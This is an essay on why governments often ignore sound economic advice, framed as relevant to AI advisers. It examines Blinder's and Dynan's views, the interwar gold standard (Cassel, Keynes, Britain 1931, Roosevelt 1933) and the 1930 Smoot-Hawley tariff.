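# Why good economic advice is often ignored, and what that means for AI advisers

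## What makes economic advice correct, and what counts as following it

Governments turn some of economists' recommendations on money, trade, taxes and regulation into law within a few years, but leave others for decades even though most economists agree on them. In the United States, economics is the only social science with an office in the White House and, through the central bank, control over a major branch of policy. Yet there are many areas where economists broadly agree and policymakers do not seem to care, according to *The influence of economists on public policy* (Oxford University Press, 2015). An AI adviser, meaning a system that analyses and recommends while people make the decisions, may face the same barriers to having its advice followed, however good its analysis is.

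### Three senses of "correct"

People can mean different things when they call economic advice correct. Advice is *vindicated* if later evidence supports it. It was *knowable* if the data and reasoning available when it was given were enough to show that it was the better choice. It had *expert consensus* if most qualified economists at the time agreed with it. Advice can have any one of these properties without the others.

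Different tests of whether economic advice was correct can give different results, as they did for the inflation that followed the pandemic. *Reclaiming a Policy Role for Economists* (2025), by Karen Dynan, a Harvard economist and former chief economist of the US Treasury, describes how many economists gave too much weight to temporary causes and underestimated how long inflation would last. Forecasters had not anticipated Russia's war in Ukraine, which pushed prices up, so anyone who predicted the inflation of 2022 a year ahead was partly lucky. But Dynan thinks different policies might have softened the surge in countries where excessive demand was part of the cause, and economists can at least try to estimate demand in advance. A government that dismissed the pessimists in 2021 therefore ignored advice that turned out right and was partly knowable at the time, but that most economists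 probably did not support.

Consensus is the easiest property to measure. In *Consensus among economists 2020*, Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez (2021) surveyed members of the American Economic Association and compared their answers with earlier rounds going back four decades. By one of their measures, a proposition has consensus if at least two-thirds of respondents take the same side. By another, it needs a relative entropy index of 0.8 or less, where 0 means everyone gave the same answer and 1 means the answers were spread evenly over the options. They call these cut-offs "somewhat arbitrary" in their online appendix, *Alternative consensus measures*, and repeat the comparison using plain averages.

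They found more agreement in 2020 than in earlier surveys, including stronger support for actively using fiscal policy (government spending and taxation) to steer the economy. Consensus can also weaken. When Blinder published a book on economic policy in 1987, economists broadly opposed both rent control and minimum wages, according to a review, Reason's *Senior Advisor but Hold the Macro*. They have continued to agree about rent control, and in a 2009 compilation cited by the World Economic Forum (2014), at least 90% of economists accepted that it reduces the supply of housing. But the consensus on minimum wages has not lasted. David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania in the early 1990s and found no loss of jobs from a higher minimum wage, and economists have argued about it since.

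A minister has to decide before events show whether the advice was right, and usually lacks the training to judge what can be known at the time. But a layperson can see whether most economists agree. So a government may have acted sensibly in following a consensus that later fails, and it has not obviously blundered if it ignores a lone dissenter who later proves right.

The word "correct" also can't cover everything in a piece of advice, because advice combines a prediction with a goal. Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist who served in Bill Clinton's White House and then as vice chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, writes in *Will the twain ever meet?* (2024) that free trade makes society as a whole better off but not everyone in it. He regards the case for free trade as incomplete until the losers are compensated, which rarely happens. A politician who accepts every forecast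 but votes against free trade to protect a steel town has made no mistake about economics.

### Heard, believed, acted on

Uptake means that a decision-maker adopts the recommended policy. Hearing the advice, praising it, or agreeing with it in private does not count.

Blinder saw firsthand that politicians can understand economic advice and still not follow it. In *Economic Advice and Political Decisions* (2005), he describes the 1993 fight over a constitutional amendment that would have required a balanced federal budget. Clinton agreed with his economists that the amendment was bad economics and opposed it in a letter that Blinder drafted. The same arguments failed in Congress. Many members knew them all and were still ready to vote for the amendment, some because they had promised to in their campaigns.

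Leon Panetta, the budget director and a former congressman, beat the amendment by appealing to senators' political interests. His side warned farm-state senators about farm subsidies and defence-minded senators about procurement. It also gave wavering members an alternative amendment that exempted Social Security and had no chance of passing, so that they could vote for it and tell voters they had supported a balanced budget. Congress rejected the original amendment, as the economists wanted, but by Blinder's account their reasoning "counted for little". The outcome meets the definition of uptake, but it is very weak evidence that good arguments persuade legislatures.

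Politicians also cite economists without taking their advice. In *The Lamppost Theory of Economic Policy* (2019), Blinder names this after an old joke about a drunk who uses a lamppost for support, not illumination. For example, a politician who has already chosen a tax cut looks for an economist who favours it. Anyone who measured influence by counting citations or invitations to testify would wrongly include such cases.

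Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001), in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, tried to measure the whole path from sharing research to applying it. They wrote to 3,252 social scientists at Canadian universities in 1998 and got 1,229 usable replies. Of these, 868 researchers had at least sometimes passed results on to practitioners, 800 reported that practitioners had read and understood them, and 630 that practitioners had cited them. At the later stages, 534 had seen efforts to adopt the results, 460 had seen them influence a decision, and 412 had seen them applied.

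The biggest single loss comes at the first step, where 361 researchers rarely or never passed their results on to practitioners. Nearly half of the other 868 got all the way to application. This is a much more encouraging result than Blinder's, partly because the researchers graded themselves, an answer of "sometimes" counted as success, and acting on most social research does not require a politician to take on a lobby. More usefully, the study found that the audience's receptiveness predicted progress at every step up to influence on a decision, while a researcher's focus on users' needs did not predict it at any of them.

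Governments can also follow advice only in part, and then we need to specify what they adopted. According to Blinder, economists overwhelmingly think a carbon tax is the best way to limit emissions. In 1993 Clinton proposed something close to it, a tax on the energy content of fuels. Congress filled it with exemptions for heavy users and finally replaced it with a small rise in the gasoline tax. Under President Biden, Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidizes green investment instead. Blinder says virtually every economist would call its cost grossly inefficient, though he still thinks the world is better off with the act. Congress adopted the goal of limiting emissions but rejected the carbon tax, which was what economists had advised.

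### How advice reaches a decision

The channels differ mainly in how easily a politician can ignore them.

Staff economists are the easiest to ignore. The US Council of Economic Advisers, which Congress created in 1946, gathers and analyses economic information and advises the president. The president chooses its three members, and only the chair needs Senate approval (U.S. Code, *Council of Economic Advisers*). The members have access to the president, who is also their boss. At a confirmation hearing in June 2026, Christopher Phelan, President Trump's nominee for chair, declined to answer directly when senators asked what tariffs do to consumers (Volkova, 2026, *CEA nominee pressed on inflation, tariffs during Senate hearing*).

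Expert commissions are a little more independent of the politicians who appoint them. President Reagan appointed one under the economist Alan Greenspan when the Social Security trust fund was running low. In January 1983 it recommended both tax increases and benefit cuts, and Congress went further by raising the retirement age from 65 to 67. Blinder attributes the easy passage to the fact that the change in retirement age would not begin until 2000. The Simpson-Bowles commission on the deficit was less successful in 2010. Its twelve members of Congress split six to six along party lines, while the six public members backed the chairmen's plan five to one. A current example is the five task forces, each with three outside experts, that Kevin Warsh, the new Federal Reserve chair, set up in 2026 (Moskowitz, *Federal Reserve taps four Harvard economists to serve*). Their recommendations to the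 Fed's rate-setting committee are due by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Fed task forces are led by outsiders with chops* (2026).

Economists can also bypass officials with a public petition, which a government can ignore without consequence. International lenders such as the International Monetary Fund are much harder to ignore because they attach conditions to their loans. A government short of foreign currency may then adopt a policy none of its ministers believes in.

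Politicians can also delegate decisions to a body that can act on expert advice without asking them each time. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates this way. After the Cold War, Congress did something similar with surplus military bases. Every base had a local member of Congress to defend it, so Congress let an independent commission choose which ones to close, and the commissioners, who were not running for office, took the blame. Blinder thinks politicians will give up decisions that distribute pain but keep those that distribute favours. If he is right, delegation is possible for only some kinds of advice.

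### Blinder's rule

The best-known statement of the problem is Blinder's "Murphy's Law of Economic Policy", from *Hard Heads, Soft Hearts* (1987). It says that economists have the least influence "where they know the most and are most agreed", and the most influence where they know the least and disagree the most.

This is an aphorism from an experienced observer. Blinder supports it with cases, but it describes a pattern without explaining its cause. To test it, someone would need a list of policy questions and measures of economists' agreement and influence on each. Surveys measure agreement, but no one has a good measure of influence. Blinder also acknowledges that monetary policy is a large exception, because economists have great influence over it.

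Another reason for caution is that the rule would look true even if it were only half true. When governments follow advice that economists agree on, the question drops out of politics and nobody lists it any more, so only the agreed advice that meets resistance stays in view. For example, President Nixon imposed general wage and price controls in 1971, and Blinder's book still discussed the case against them sixteen years later, but hardly anyone in American politics proposes them now.

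Blinder's explanation is a stronger claim than the rule. He writes in *Worlds Apart* (2026) that it would not help much if politicians understood economics better, because economic and political logic often point in opposite directions and politicians will follow the political one. His lamppost lecture lists ignorance, ideology and interest groups among the main obstacles to sound policy, but the ignorance he means is mostly that of voters. His claim about politicians fits the balanced-budget fight well, but it would fail wherever the people in charge sincerely held a mistaken theory, because they would have needed better economics.

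### Which cases people remember

Any history of ignored advice starts from a biased sample. People remember the Swedish economist Gustav Cassel's warnings in the 1920s about a shortage of gold, and the petition that more than a thousand American economists signed against the tariff bill of 1930, because later events seemed to confirm them. Ignored advice that would have done harm leaves almost no trace.

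This distortion can be large. Suppose governments reject 100 recommendations, half of which would have worked. If historians remember 20 of the 50 good ones and 2 of the 50 bad ones, the economists were right in 20 of the 22 remembered cases, or 91%, even though they were right in only 50% of all cases. Some rejected advice is remembered even though it may have been bad. In March 1981, 364 economists signed a letter to *The Times* attacking the British government's budget policy. The government kept the policy, output began to recover that year while unemployment kept rising, and people still argue about who was right.

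Ignored advice is also hard to judge because nobody tried the policy. Evidence on whether it would have worked has to come from another country that took the same advice, or from the same country at a later date. Cases with such a comparison deserve more weight than those where a disaster followed a warning. They can show what stood in the way of the advice and what changed when a government finally followed it, but not how often governments are wrong to ignore economists.

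### Dynan's diagnosis

In a 2025 article, Dynan argues that economists once led major policy debates but that politicians increasingly sideline them. She thinks this is partly because politicians put ideology and expediency ahead of analysis, and because they and voters don't want to make the trade-offs that economists keep telling them are unavoidable. She also thinks that policy failures, polarization and unreliable new sources of information have reduced trust.

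She blames economists for the rest. Most were slow to see the US housing bubble before 2008, and many misjudged inflation after the pandemic. They also expected workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports to find new ones, but many of those workers could not or would not move. She recommends that economists admit mistakes, listen to people's concerns, protect the integrity of data, and talk plainly to politicians and the public. In a podcast the following month, *Karen Dynan on Regaining Lost Ground in Policy Influence* (2025), she added that she had seen too much solid research rejected because its authors presented it too densely.

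Her worry about data soon seemed justified. In August 2025 President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics over weak employment numbers. A year later the Senate approved a successor, the career economist Brett Matsumoto (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*).

Blinder would dispute that economists used to have more influence. He quotes complaints from the 1970s that they had almost none, and writes that little has changed since. Neither he nor Dynan measures influence over time. Dynan's remedies also don't address all the causes she gives. Plain language and candour might win back trust, but they would do little about a politician who understands the trade-off and finds it inconvenient.

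### Six explanations

When economic advice isn't followed, decision-makers may have believed a different theory, as they did under the interwar gold standard. Concentrated interests, small groups with a lot at stake, may have organized and won, as in the history of American tariffs. A government may have accepted the advice but been unable to keep the promise it required, as happened with promises of low inflation before central banks became independent. Voters may have rejected a reform that would have helped most of them because they couldn't tell in advance who would gain. The public may not have believed economists. The advice may also have been incomplete or wrong, in which case people had good reason to ignore it.

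## Decision-makers believed a different theory: the gold standard, 1920–1936

Under a gold standard, a currency is exchangeable for gold at a fixed price, which ties the money supply to gold reserves. Most countries left gold during the First World War, inflated their currencies, and spent the 1920s trying to return. From 1920, the Swedish economist Gustav Cassel warned that they risked causing a severe depression. The Great Depression began in 1929, and most economic historians now explain it much as he did. Yet governments stayed on gold for years, mostly because they believed that leaving it would be worse. This makes the interwar gold standard the strongest case for the view that decision-makers' beliefs can lead them to reject good advice.

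### How a fixed gold price produced deflation

When central banks want more gold than the mines supply, gold has to become more valuable. But a gold standard fixes its price in money, which in the United States had been $20.67 an ounce since 1834, so an ounce could buy more only if other prices fell. If *E* is the dollar price of an ounce and *g* is the number of baskets of goods an ounce buys, then a basket costs *P* = *E*/*g*. With *E* fixed, a 25% rise in *g* means a 20% fall in the general price level.

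Central banks spread this pressure from country to country. The law usually required them to hold gold worth a minimum share of the notes they issued, called the cover ratio. Suppose the ratio is 40% and a central bank holds only the minimum. If £10 million of gold leaves the country, the bank must withdraw £25 million of notes or raise interest rates to attract the gold back. If it raises rates, it draws gold out of a neighbouring country, whose central bank then faces the same choice.

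Central banks that gained gold were under no such pressure. They could issue more money, and rising prices at home would eventually send some of the gold abroad. But they could also leave the gold in the vault and keep the money supply unchanged, which economists call sterilizing it. The United States and France did this from 1928, according to the economic historian Douglas Irwin in *Who Anticipated the Great Depression?* (2014). The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates to curb stock market speculation, which attracted gold. France had rejoined the gold standard with an undervalued franc, and its central bank was exchanging its foreign currency for gold.

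Cassel and two colleagues collected figures on the result in a draft report of January 1932, which Irwin reprints:

| Monetary gold, $ millions | January 1, 1929 | June 30, 1931 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1,259 | 2,221 | +952 |
| United States | 4,141 | 4,956 | +815 |
| Rest of the world, without the USSR | 5,450 | 4,600 | −850 |
| Total | 10,850 | 11,767 | +917 |

The world's total gold stock grew by about 3.3% a year, so the world as a whole was not running out. But the countries that lost gold had to tighten credit, and the two that gained gold did not loosen theirs. Wholesale prices around the world began to fall sharply in late summer 1929.

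Falling prices do damage mainly because debts and wages are fixed in money. If prices drop by 20%, a farmer has to sell 25% more wheat to make the same mortgage payment. If employers can't cut wages as fast as their prices fall, they lay people off. New borrowing becomes expensive too, because a loan at 4% costs about 10% in real terms when prices are falling by 6% a year. As borrowers default, banks weaken and depositors withdraw their money, so the banks lend less and prices fall further.

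In the United States, cash and bank reserves grew by 18.3% between September 1929 and April 1933, but the broader money supply, which includes bank deposits, shrank by 34.7%. Sebastian Edwards, an economist at UCLA, reports these figures in *Academics as Economic Advisers* (2015). A central bank can normally stop such a contraction by lending freely to troubled banks. But Eichengreen argues in *Golden Fetters*, the best-known history of the episode, that the gold standard was the main obstacle to doing so. A central bank that created money to rescue its banks risked losing the gold it needed to keep its currency at a fixed price in gold.

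### Cassel's warnings

Cassel was arguably the most famous economist in the world in the early 1920s. In March 1920 he published a rule of thumb in the *Economic Journal*, based on data from 1850 to 1910, that the world's stock of gold had to grow by about 3% a year to keep prices stable. That was roughly the pace of economic growth. If the stock grew more slowly, prices would tend to fall. He expected the mines to produce less while more countries returned to the gold standard and built up reserves. The resulting fall in prices, he wrote, would "cause a severe economic depression".

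In 1921 he explained the mechanism to the League of Nations, using the sharp American recession of 1920–21 as his example. Wages had not fallen with prices, so unemployment rose. Debtors could not repay, which threatened the banks and made them restrict credit. Since nobody could do much about the supply of gold, he wanted governments to agree to limit the demand for it by keeping gold coins out of circulation and lowering their cover ratios. He later argued that no central bank needed a ratio of 60% when 30% would do.

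Governments came close to adopting this plan in 1922. Cassel sat on the expert committee of an international economic conference at Genoa, along with Ralph Hawtrey, a British Treasury economist who shared many of his concerns but predicted a depression less directly. Dozens of governments at the conference accepted the committee's sound advice and passed a resolution calling for a convention "to centralize and coordinate the demand for gold", but nobody ever drew up the convention.

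By the mid-1920s people were paying less attention to Cassel, partly through his own fault. Growth in gold output had fallen sharply between 1916 and 1922, as he had said, but then it picked up. The slowdown had no effect on world prices, because few countries were back on gold. By 1927 he had been warning for seven years about a shortage that had not hurt anyone. Irwin, who admires Cassel, admits that until mid-1928 it was excusable to dismiss him as "an old crank".

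Since 1926, Cassel had worried more about central banks competing for gold than about mine output, and this version of the warning proved correct. As the table above shows, the world's gold stock grew slightly faster than his 3% rule required during the years when prices collapsed, so the rule alone would not have predicted the collapse. His remedy, restraining central banks' demand for gold, was sound all along, but for much of the decade he defended it with a mistaken forecast about mining.

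Cassel got another chance to influence policy in 1928, when the League of Nations set up a group of experts called the Gold Delegation and asked him to join. It first met in August 1929, as the slump was beginning. Cassel warned of "grave economic danger ahead" and wanted to publish a report quickly. But the leading central banks did not want outsiders judging their policies and refused to cooperate, and the delegation's members disagreed among themselves. Their first interim report, in 1930, was full of statistics, and Irwin calls the second, in 1931, "devoid of substance".

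In January 1932 Cassel's side submitted a draft that blamed gold hoarding by France and the United States. The majority rejected it and in June, nine months after Britain left the gold standard, published a report that blamed economic disruption left over from the war. Cassel replied in a two-page dissent that the world had prospered until 1929 despite that disruption, so something must have changed then.

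### Keynes and Churchill

John Maynard Keynes called the gold standard a "barbarous relic" in 1923. Two years later Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British Treasury, put the pound back on gold at its prewar value of $4.86. Keynes thought this was about 10% too high. British exporters could compete at that rate only if they cut wages by a similar amount, and the Bank of England could force those cuts only by restricting credit until enough people lost their jobs. Keynes made this argument to Churchill at a dinner a month before the decision and later published it as *The Economic Consequences of Mr. Churchill*. Churchill instead followed the advice of the Treasury and the Bank, which expected the gap to be small and temporary.

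In a 1923 lecture in London, Cassel had already complained that politicians promised to restore their currencies to their old value without ever mentioning the fall in prices and the unemployment that this required. He called it "a spasmodic clinging to beloved illusions".

Years of deflation in Britain proved Keynes right about 1925, but he did not conclude that the country should leave gold again. In January 1929 he wrote that events were proving Cassel right about the scramble for reserves. Yet in February 1930, with the slump well under way, he told an official committee that he would not recommend leaving and "would not even talk about it". He thought leaving would break faith with Britain's creditors and raise the cost of its foreign-currency debts. He therefore looked for remedies that a country could use while on gold, including public works and even tariffs, which American economists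 were about to petition against. It was only in the week before Britain left gold that he wrote to a friend that devaluation was the answer, adding that he was almost alone in saying so openly.

### The gold standard as a mentality

In *The Gold Standard and the Great Depression* (2000), Barry Eichengreen and Peter Temin argue that leaders stuck with gold as the depression deepened because they shared a "mentality", which they reinforced in each other by the way they talked about policy. They regarded the gold value of the currency as a contract that no honest government could break, even if keeping it meant mass unemployment. In Eichengreen and Temin's account, these leaders did not change their minds. Newly powerful voters and unions finally defeated them, after their policies had dragged the world into the depression.

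The political scientist Peter Hall developed a more general version of this idea in 1993. He used the term *policy paradigm* for the shared framework officials use to decide what goals to pursue and which instruments to use, and to understand the problems they face. Officials easily change the setting of an instrument, and with more effort they switch instruments. They rarely change their goals, and usually do so only after failures that the old framework cannot explain. For the Bank of England, raising its interest rate by a point was a change of setting, and borrowing from foreign bankers instead was a change of instrument. Letting the pound float to keep prices stable at home would have meant a new goal.

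Advice that requires a new goal tends to sound irresponsible to people inside the existing paradigm, and defenders of the gold standard had evidence for their view. Britain had grown rich on gold, while Germany and Austria had recently had hyperinflation with paper currencies. Officials also had no low-risk way to test the alternative, as James Morrison, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, points out in *Shocking Intellectual Austerity* (2016). A government can cut a tariff on a few goods and restore it if things go badly, but leaving gold damages its credibility at once, even if it later returns. Officials who expected disaster were therefore unwilling to leave gold and find out whether they were right.

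### Britain leaves by accident, 1931

Morrison's evidence on what British leaders believed comes largely from cabinet minutes, diaries and the Bank of England's archives. It shows that they said much the same in private as in public. Philip Snowden, the Labour finance minister, told the cabinet that leaving gold would halve workers' standard of living.

In July 1931 a banking crisis in central Europe set off a run on the pound, and the Bank of England spent half its international reserves in a month. The governor, Montagu Norman, responded in the traditional way by raising the interest rate, first to 3.5% and then to 4.5%, before having a nervous breakdown. His deputy, Ernest Harvey, thought that investors were worried about the government's budget deficit and would take further rate increases as a sign of panic. He borrowed abroad and pressed the government for deep spending cuts, above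 all in unemployment benefits.

The Trades Union Congress, using arguments from Keynes, answered that the cuts would increase unemployment and that devaluation would in theory be the most effective thing Britain could do alone. Half the cabinet rejected the benefit cuts Harvey wanted, but no minister proposed devaluing. Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald thought the unions did not understand the crisis. He left most of his party behind and formed a coalition with the Conservatives to save the pound, which he called "political suicide".

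The coalition passed the austere budget, but the run resumed. On Friday, September 18, the Bank lost £18 million and decided to stop selling gold, and Parliament suspended the gold standard the following Monday. Most historians say that the markets forced Britain off gold. Morrison disagrees and argues that Harvey wanted a temporary suspension to postpone an election, because he feared that voters would remove the gold standard's supporters from office. The Bank had kept its rate at 4.5% while Germany raised its rate as high as 15%, and it turned down a further French credit of £50 million the weekend before the suspension.

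Morrison's account of Harvey's motive is partly inference, and nobody can know whether higher rates would have saved the pound for long. Either way, Britain's leaders changed their minds about Keynes's argument only after the country had left gold. The pound fell from $4.86 to $3.40 in the first week. It touched $3.23 before settling between $3.40 and $3.80, and there was no hyperinflation. In October a Treasury official who had been one of Keynes's firmest critics got in touch with him. By early 1932 another official, Frederick Phillips, was calling for "cheap money and plenty of it". The Bank had raised its rate to 6% when it suspended gold payments, but had cut it to 2% by July 1932 and kept it there until August 1939.

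This sequence fits Hall's idea of a paradigm, except that officials usually start experimenting after they have lost faith in the old framework, and British officials still believed in theirs when they ran the experiment by accident. Mass politics doesn't explain the sequence well. In the election a month after the suspension, the coalition campaigned on a stable currency, using old German banknotes as props, and voters backed the parties most closely associated with gold. The Conservatives won 470 seats, and Labour lost 215 of the 267 it had held.

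Britain's experience also shows a limit of delegating decisions to experts. The Bank of England was the most independent central bank of its day, but its independence did not help Keynes, because the Bank's experts were among the firmest believers in gold.

### Roosevelt leaves by choice, 1933

The United States had much more freedom to choose. In April 1933 it still had over $4 billion in monetary gold, well above what the law required. Gold had been flowing out, but Edwards attributes this to uncertainty about how the new president, Franklin Roosevelt, would handle a banking crisis. Roosevelt took the country off the gold standard on April 19, six weeks after his inauguration.

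Former president Herbert Hoover later claimed that Roosevelt's advisers had planned this in secret during the 1932 campaign. Edwards went through their papers, diaries and memoirs and found no plan. The core of the group, known as the Brains Trust, was three Columbia University professors. Raymond Moley and Adolf Berle taught law. Rexford Tugwell was an economist, but his fields were industry and agriculture. "We were not monetary theorists, and we said so repeatedly," he wrote later. They thought the currency might be worth experimenting with, but they put public works and help for farmers first.

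They could easily have consulted Irving Fisher of Yale, who had been promoting a "compensated dollar" since before the war. Under his plan, the government would hold the general price level steady by raising the dollar price of gold when prices fell and lowering it when they rose. Undoing the deflation would first require one large increase. Edwards calculates that in late 1932 Fisher's formula implied a gold price of about $32 to return prices to their 1926 level. Tugwell had cautiously endorsed the scheme in a 1925 textbook, and in January 1933 he wrote in his diary that the country ought to go off gold in its international dealings. But he found Fisher overbearing and a bit of a fanatic, and noted with some satisfaction that he had mostly avoided him.

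Roosevelt did turn to one economist, George Warren of Cornell University. Warren had met him only twice before July 1933, both times in a large group, so he can't have been behind the decision to leave gold. But Warren's ideas dominated policy in the second half of the year. He thought raising the price of gold would raise the prices of farm goods. Roosevelt had been watching the price of cotton, which had fallen to 6.5 cents a pound in 1932, and wanted it above 10 cents by the end of 1933. The government began buying gold at steadily higher prices, and in January 1934 it fixed the price at $35 an ounce.

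Warren's theory was probably worse than Fisher's. Fisher expected a higher gold price to work by increasing the quantity of money, but Warren denied that his analysis had anything to do with the quantity of money. The evidence favours Fisher. After the devaluation, large amounts of gold flowed into the country and made the money supply grow rapidly. Edwards quotes research by the economist Christina Romer that treats this growth as a crucial source of the recovery. Roosevelt followed Warren, whose policy was roughly right although his reason for it was wrong. Roosevelt already wanted higher farm prices, and Warren offered a simple way to get them.

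### What happened after countries left

Countries left gold at different times, so economists can compare them. *The Ends of 27 Big Depressions* (Ellison, Lee and O'Rourke, 2024), the most thorough comparison, tests the idea that leaving gold helped countries recover by changing people's expectations about prices. If people stop expecting deflation, the real interest rate (the ordinary rate minus expected inflation) falls, and borrowing and spending become worthwhile again.

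No one surveyed inflation expectations in 1931, so the researchers estimated them from more than 230,000 monthly and quarterly observations of over 1,500 variables. They used a forecasting method that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses today, which condenses each country's data series into a few underlying factors. They fitted the model to data from before the depression, and for each month they gave it only the figures available at the time. Production statistics, for example, went in three months late. The result is an estimate of what a well-informed person could have expected, which may differ from what ordinary people did expect.

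They found that expected inflation rose after countries left gold on clearly defined dates, and three statistical methods for separating cause from coincidence suggest that leaving caused the rise. One method compares each country that left with a weighted mix of similar countries that stayed. In an earlier version of the study, *The Ends of 30 Big Depressions* (2020), the Netherlands, which remained on gold until 1936, made up 93% of the mix compared with Sweden.

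In the 2020 version, expected inflation rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points in 14 countries with clear departure dates, measured from departure to the real interest rate's first low point or the end of the data. The real rate fell by an average of 8.5 points over the same period, but the fall varied widely, with 13.4 points in Sweden, 6.5 in Britain and 3 in British India. These are simple before-and-after changes, so other events may account for part of them.

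The evidence on output is more mixed. Two years after countries left gold, output had risen by an average of 21% in the six with enough data, but by only 6% in Britain. In Canada it fell by 17.5% in the first year and was 3% higher after two. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the 2024 article, output kept declining in several countries after they left. The case for leaving gold therefore rests mainly on expectations and interest rates, and on the broader pattern that countries on gold did not begin to recover until they left.

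This vindicates the advice to leave gold. It doesn't directly test Cassel's advice for most of the 1920s, to stay on gold and share it better, because no group of governments tried that. But in 1921 he had predicted that countries would abandon gold if they failed to restrain their demand for it. When Sweden left gold in 1931, he played a major role in shifting its monetary policy towards stable prices.

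### Was it really the theory?

Concentrated interests explain at most part of the support for the gold standard. Lenders gain from deflation, at least until their borrowers go bankrupt, and London's financiers had close ties to the government. But lobbying by creditors cannot easily explain why Labour's leaders sacrificed their careers to defend the gold standard, or why a Conservative government did not return to it when it could have. Interests may have influenced who was willing to doubt the theory, since the unions were the main organized group to question the bankers' advice and their members had the most to lose from it. They do not explain why so many people harmed by the policy believed the theory behind it.

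The central banks' interests mattered more for Cassel's original plan, which needed international cooperation. A central bank with little gold took a risk if it lowered its cover ratio while others kept hoarding. This can help explain why countries that were losing gold did not follow his advice. It does not excuse the United States, which Cassel thought could have released a large part of its gold without using the gold legally required to back its currency.

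Fear of inflation, sometimes treated as a rival explanation, was the core of the mistaken theory. The fear was reasonable in 1925, so soon after Germany's hyperinflation, but harder to defend once Britain had left the gold standard and prices had not soared. British officials changed their minds within months, but France, the Netherlands and Switzerland stayed on gold until 1936, despite five years of British evidence. Seeing the alternative work at home apparently persuaded officials much more than seeing it work abroad.

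The main obstacle to the advice was a sincere and widely shared belief that leaving gold would bring inflation and chaos. Each country got past it differently. A currency crisis forced Britain off gold, and the results then changed officials' minds. In the United States, voters replaced a president who was committed to gold with one who wasn't. France left gold in 1936 under a left-wing government elected that spring. Eichengreen and Temin's argument about mass politics fits the United States and France better than Britain. No economist in any of the three countries persuaded a government that believed in gold to give it up. MacDonald was acting against his own political interests on the basis of bad economics, so this case does not fit Alan Blinder's view that it would not help much if politicians understood economics better.

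But he would have had trouble finding better advice by asking other economists. Friedrich Hayek, then lecturing at the London School of Economics, held that money had been too loose before 1929 and that Cassel's remedy would make the slump worse. Knut Wicksell, another leading Swedish economist, had disagreed with Cassel and argued that falling prices were no great problem. Fisher, who was right about the dollar, had said in 1929 that stock prices had reached a permanently high plateau. Cassel was in the minority even on the Gold Delegation. Nobody surveyed economists at the time, but few seem to have agreed with him, and after the Second World War the profession largely forgot him. Uneasy Money's *Friedman and Schwartz, Eichengreen and Temin, Hawtrey and Cassel* (2019) notes that early Keynesian accounts of the depression largely overlooked the role of gold.

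Cassel's advice turned out to be right, and policymakers could have known this at least partly from what had happened in America in 1920–21, but experts did not agree on it. A government that followed the majority of economists in 1930 would probably have stayed on gold.

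## Organized interests won: American tariffs since 1930

In May 1930, 1,028 American economists urged Congress to reject a bill that would raise hundreds of tariffs, and asked President Herbert Hoover to veto it if it passed. Six weeks later he signed it. Unlike Cassel, who had been in a minority among economists, the signers seem to have shared the view of most American economists. Their defeat is the standard example of organized producers beating an expert consensus.

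### Why a small group can beat a large one

The economist Mancur Olson explained how this happens in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a tariff lets 1,000 producers raise their prices and earn an extra $100,000 each, or $100 million in total. It costs 100 million consumers $1.50 each, or $150 million. The public as a whole loses $50 million, because the higher prices lead people to buy less of the product and because domestic firms use more labour and materials to make it than foreign firms would.

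The producers have good reason to fight for the tariff. If each gives $5,000 to a trade association, the association can spend $5 million on lobbying. Even if the lobbying raises the tariff's chance of passing by only ten percentage points, that increase is worth $10 million to them on average.

Only the producers lobby. A consumer who read about the bill and wrote to a senator would spend time worth more than $1.50, and one letter is very unlikely to decide the matter. If the tariff fails, the consumer saves the $1.50 whether or not he wrote. Each producer is also tempted to let others pay for the lobbying, but 1,000 firms can notice who hasn't contributed, and the largest may gain enough to pay for it alone.

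This explains why a senator from a sugar state wants a sugar tariff, but most senators come from states that grow no sugar. Producers win their votes through vote trading, also called logrolling. Suppose three states each want a tariff on their own product. Each tariff is worth 10 to the state that makes the product and costs the other two 6 each, so each tariff would fail by two to one in a separate vote. But if the sugar and lumber senators agree to support each other, both tariffs pass. Their states each gain 10 and lose 6, and the third state loses 12. If the third senator then joins the deal and gets a tariff too, each state gains 10 and loses 12, so all three are worse off than with no tariffs.

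### How Congress wrote the tariff of 1930

The bill began as help for farmers, who had struggled while the rest of the country prospered. Hoover had promised them higher tariffs in his 1928 campaign. Manufacturers weren't pressing for a new law, and unemployment was only about 3%. But once Congress opened the list of duties for revision, producers of almost everything on it turned up, and they largely determined the new duties. Irwin's *The Hawley-Smoot Tariff and the Great Depression, 1928–1932* (2017) describes 43 days and five nights of hearings in the House, with 1,100 witnesses. Most were small and medium-sized producers, and almost all of these wanted to keep or raise the duties on competing imports. The House bill raised 845 duties and lowered 82.

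At first, Democrats and Midwestern Republicans in the Senate voted together to cut many industrial duties back to their 1922 levels and to leave the duty on raw sugar at $1.75 per hundredweight. But the coalition broke up in March 1930, when the bill reached its final stage and senators could vote on the same items again. Less than two months after the first vote, the Senate raised the sugar duty to $2.50. It also reversed itself on cement and softwood lumber. Senator David Walsh of Massachusetts told his colleagues that some of them had privately admitted trading votes on all the important items. The worsening economy may have changed some votes too, but it does not easily explain why senators switched on so many unrelated goods at once.

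The bill finally passed the Senate by 44 to 42. Five Democrats voted for it, and it would have failed if two of them had voted against it. Irwin traces their support to sugar in Louisiana, wool in Wyoming and fruit in Florida.

Sugar is also the product for which we can best compare the tariff's costs and benefits. Three economists at the University of Wisconsin calculated that the existing sugar duty cost the public $289 million a year and that the new one would cost $384 million. The humorist Will Rogers joked that 120 million Americans ate sugar and 1,200 raised it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Herbert Hoover Signs the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act*. Divided among 120 million people, the $95 million increase would come to about 80 cents each per year.

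Reed Smoot managed the bill in the Senate and represented Utah, where farmers grew sugar beets. He accused the Wisconsin economists of "idiotic errors" and preferred the word of "practical sugar men", who had assured his committee that a higher duty would not threaten consumers. Lobbyists had given him an economic argument for the duty as well as a political reason to support it. Smoot was a committed protectionist and probably believed the argument, so even in this case it is hard to separate interests from beliefs.

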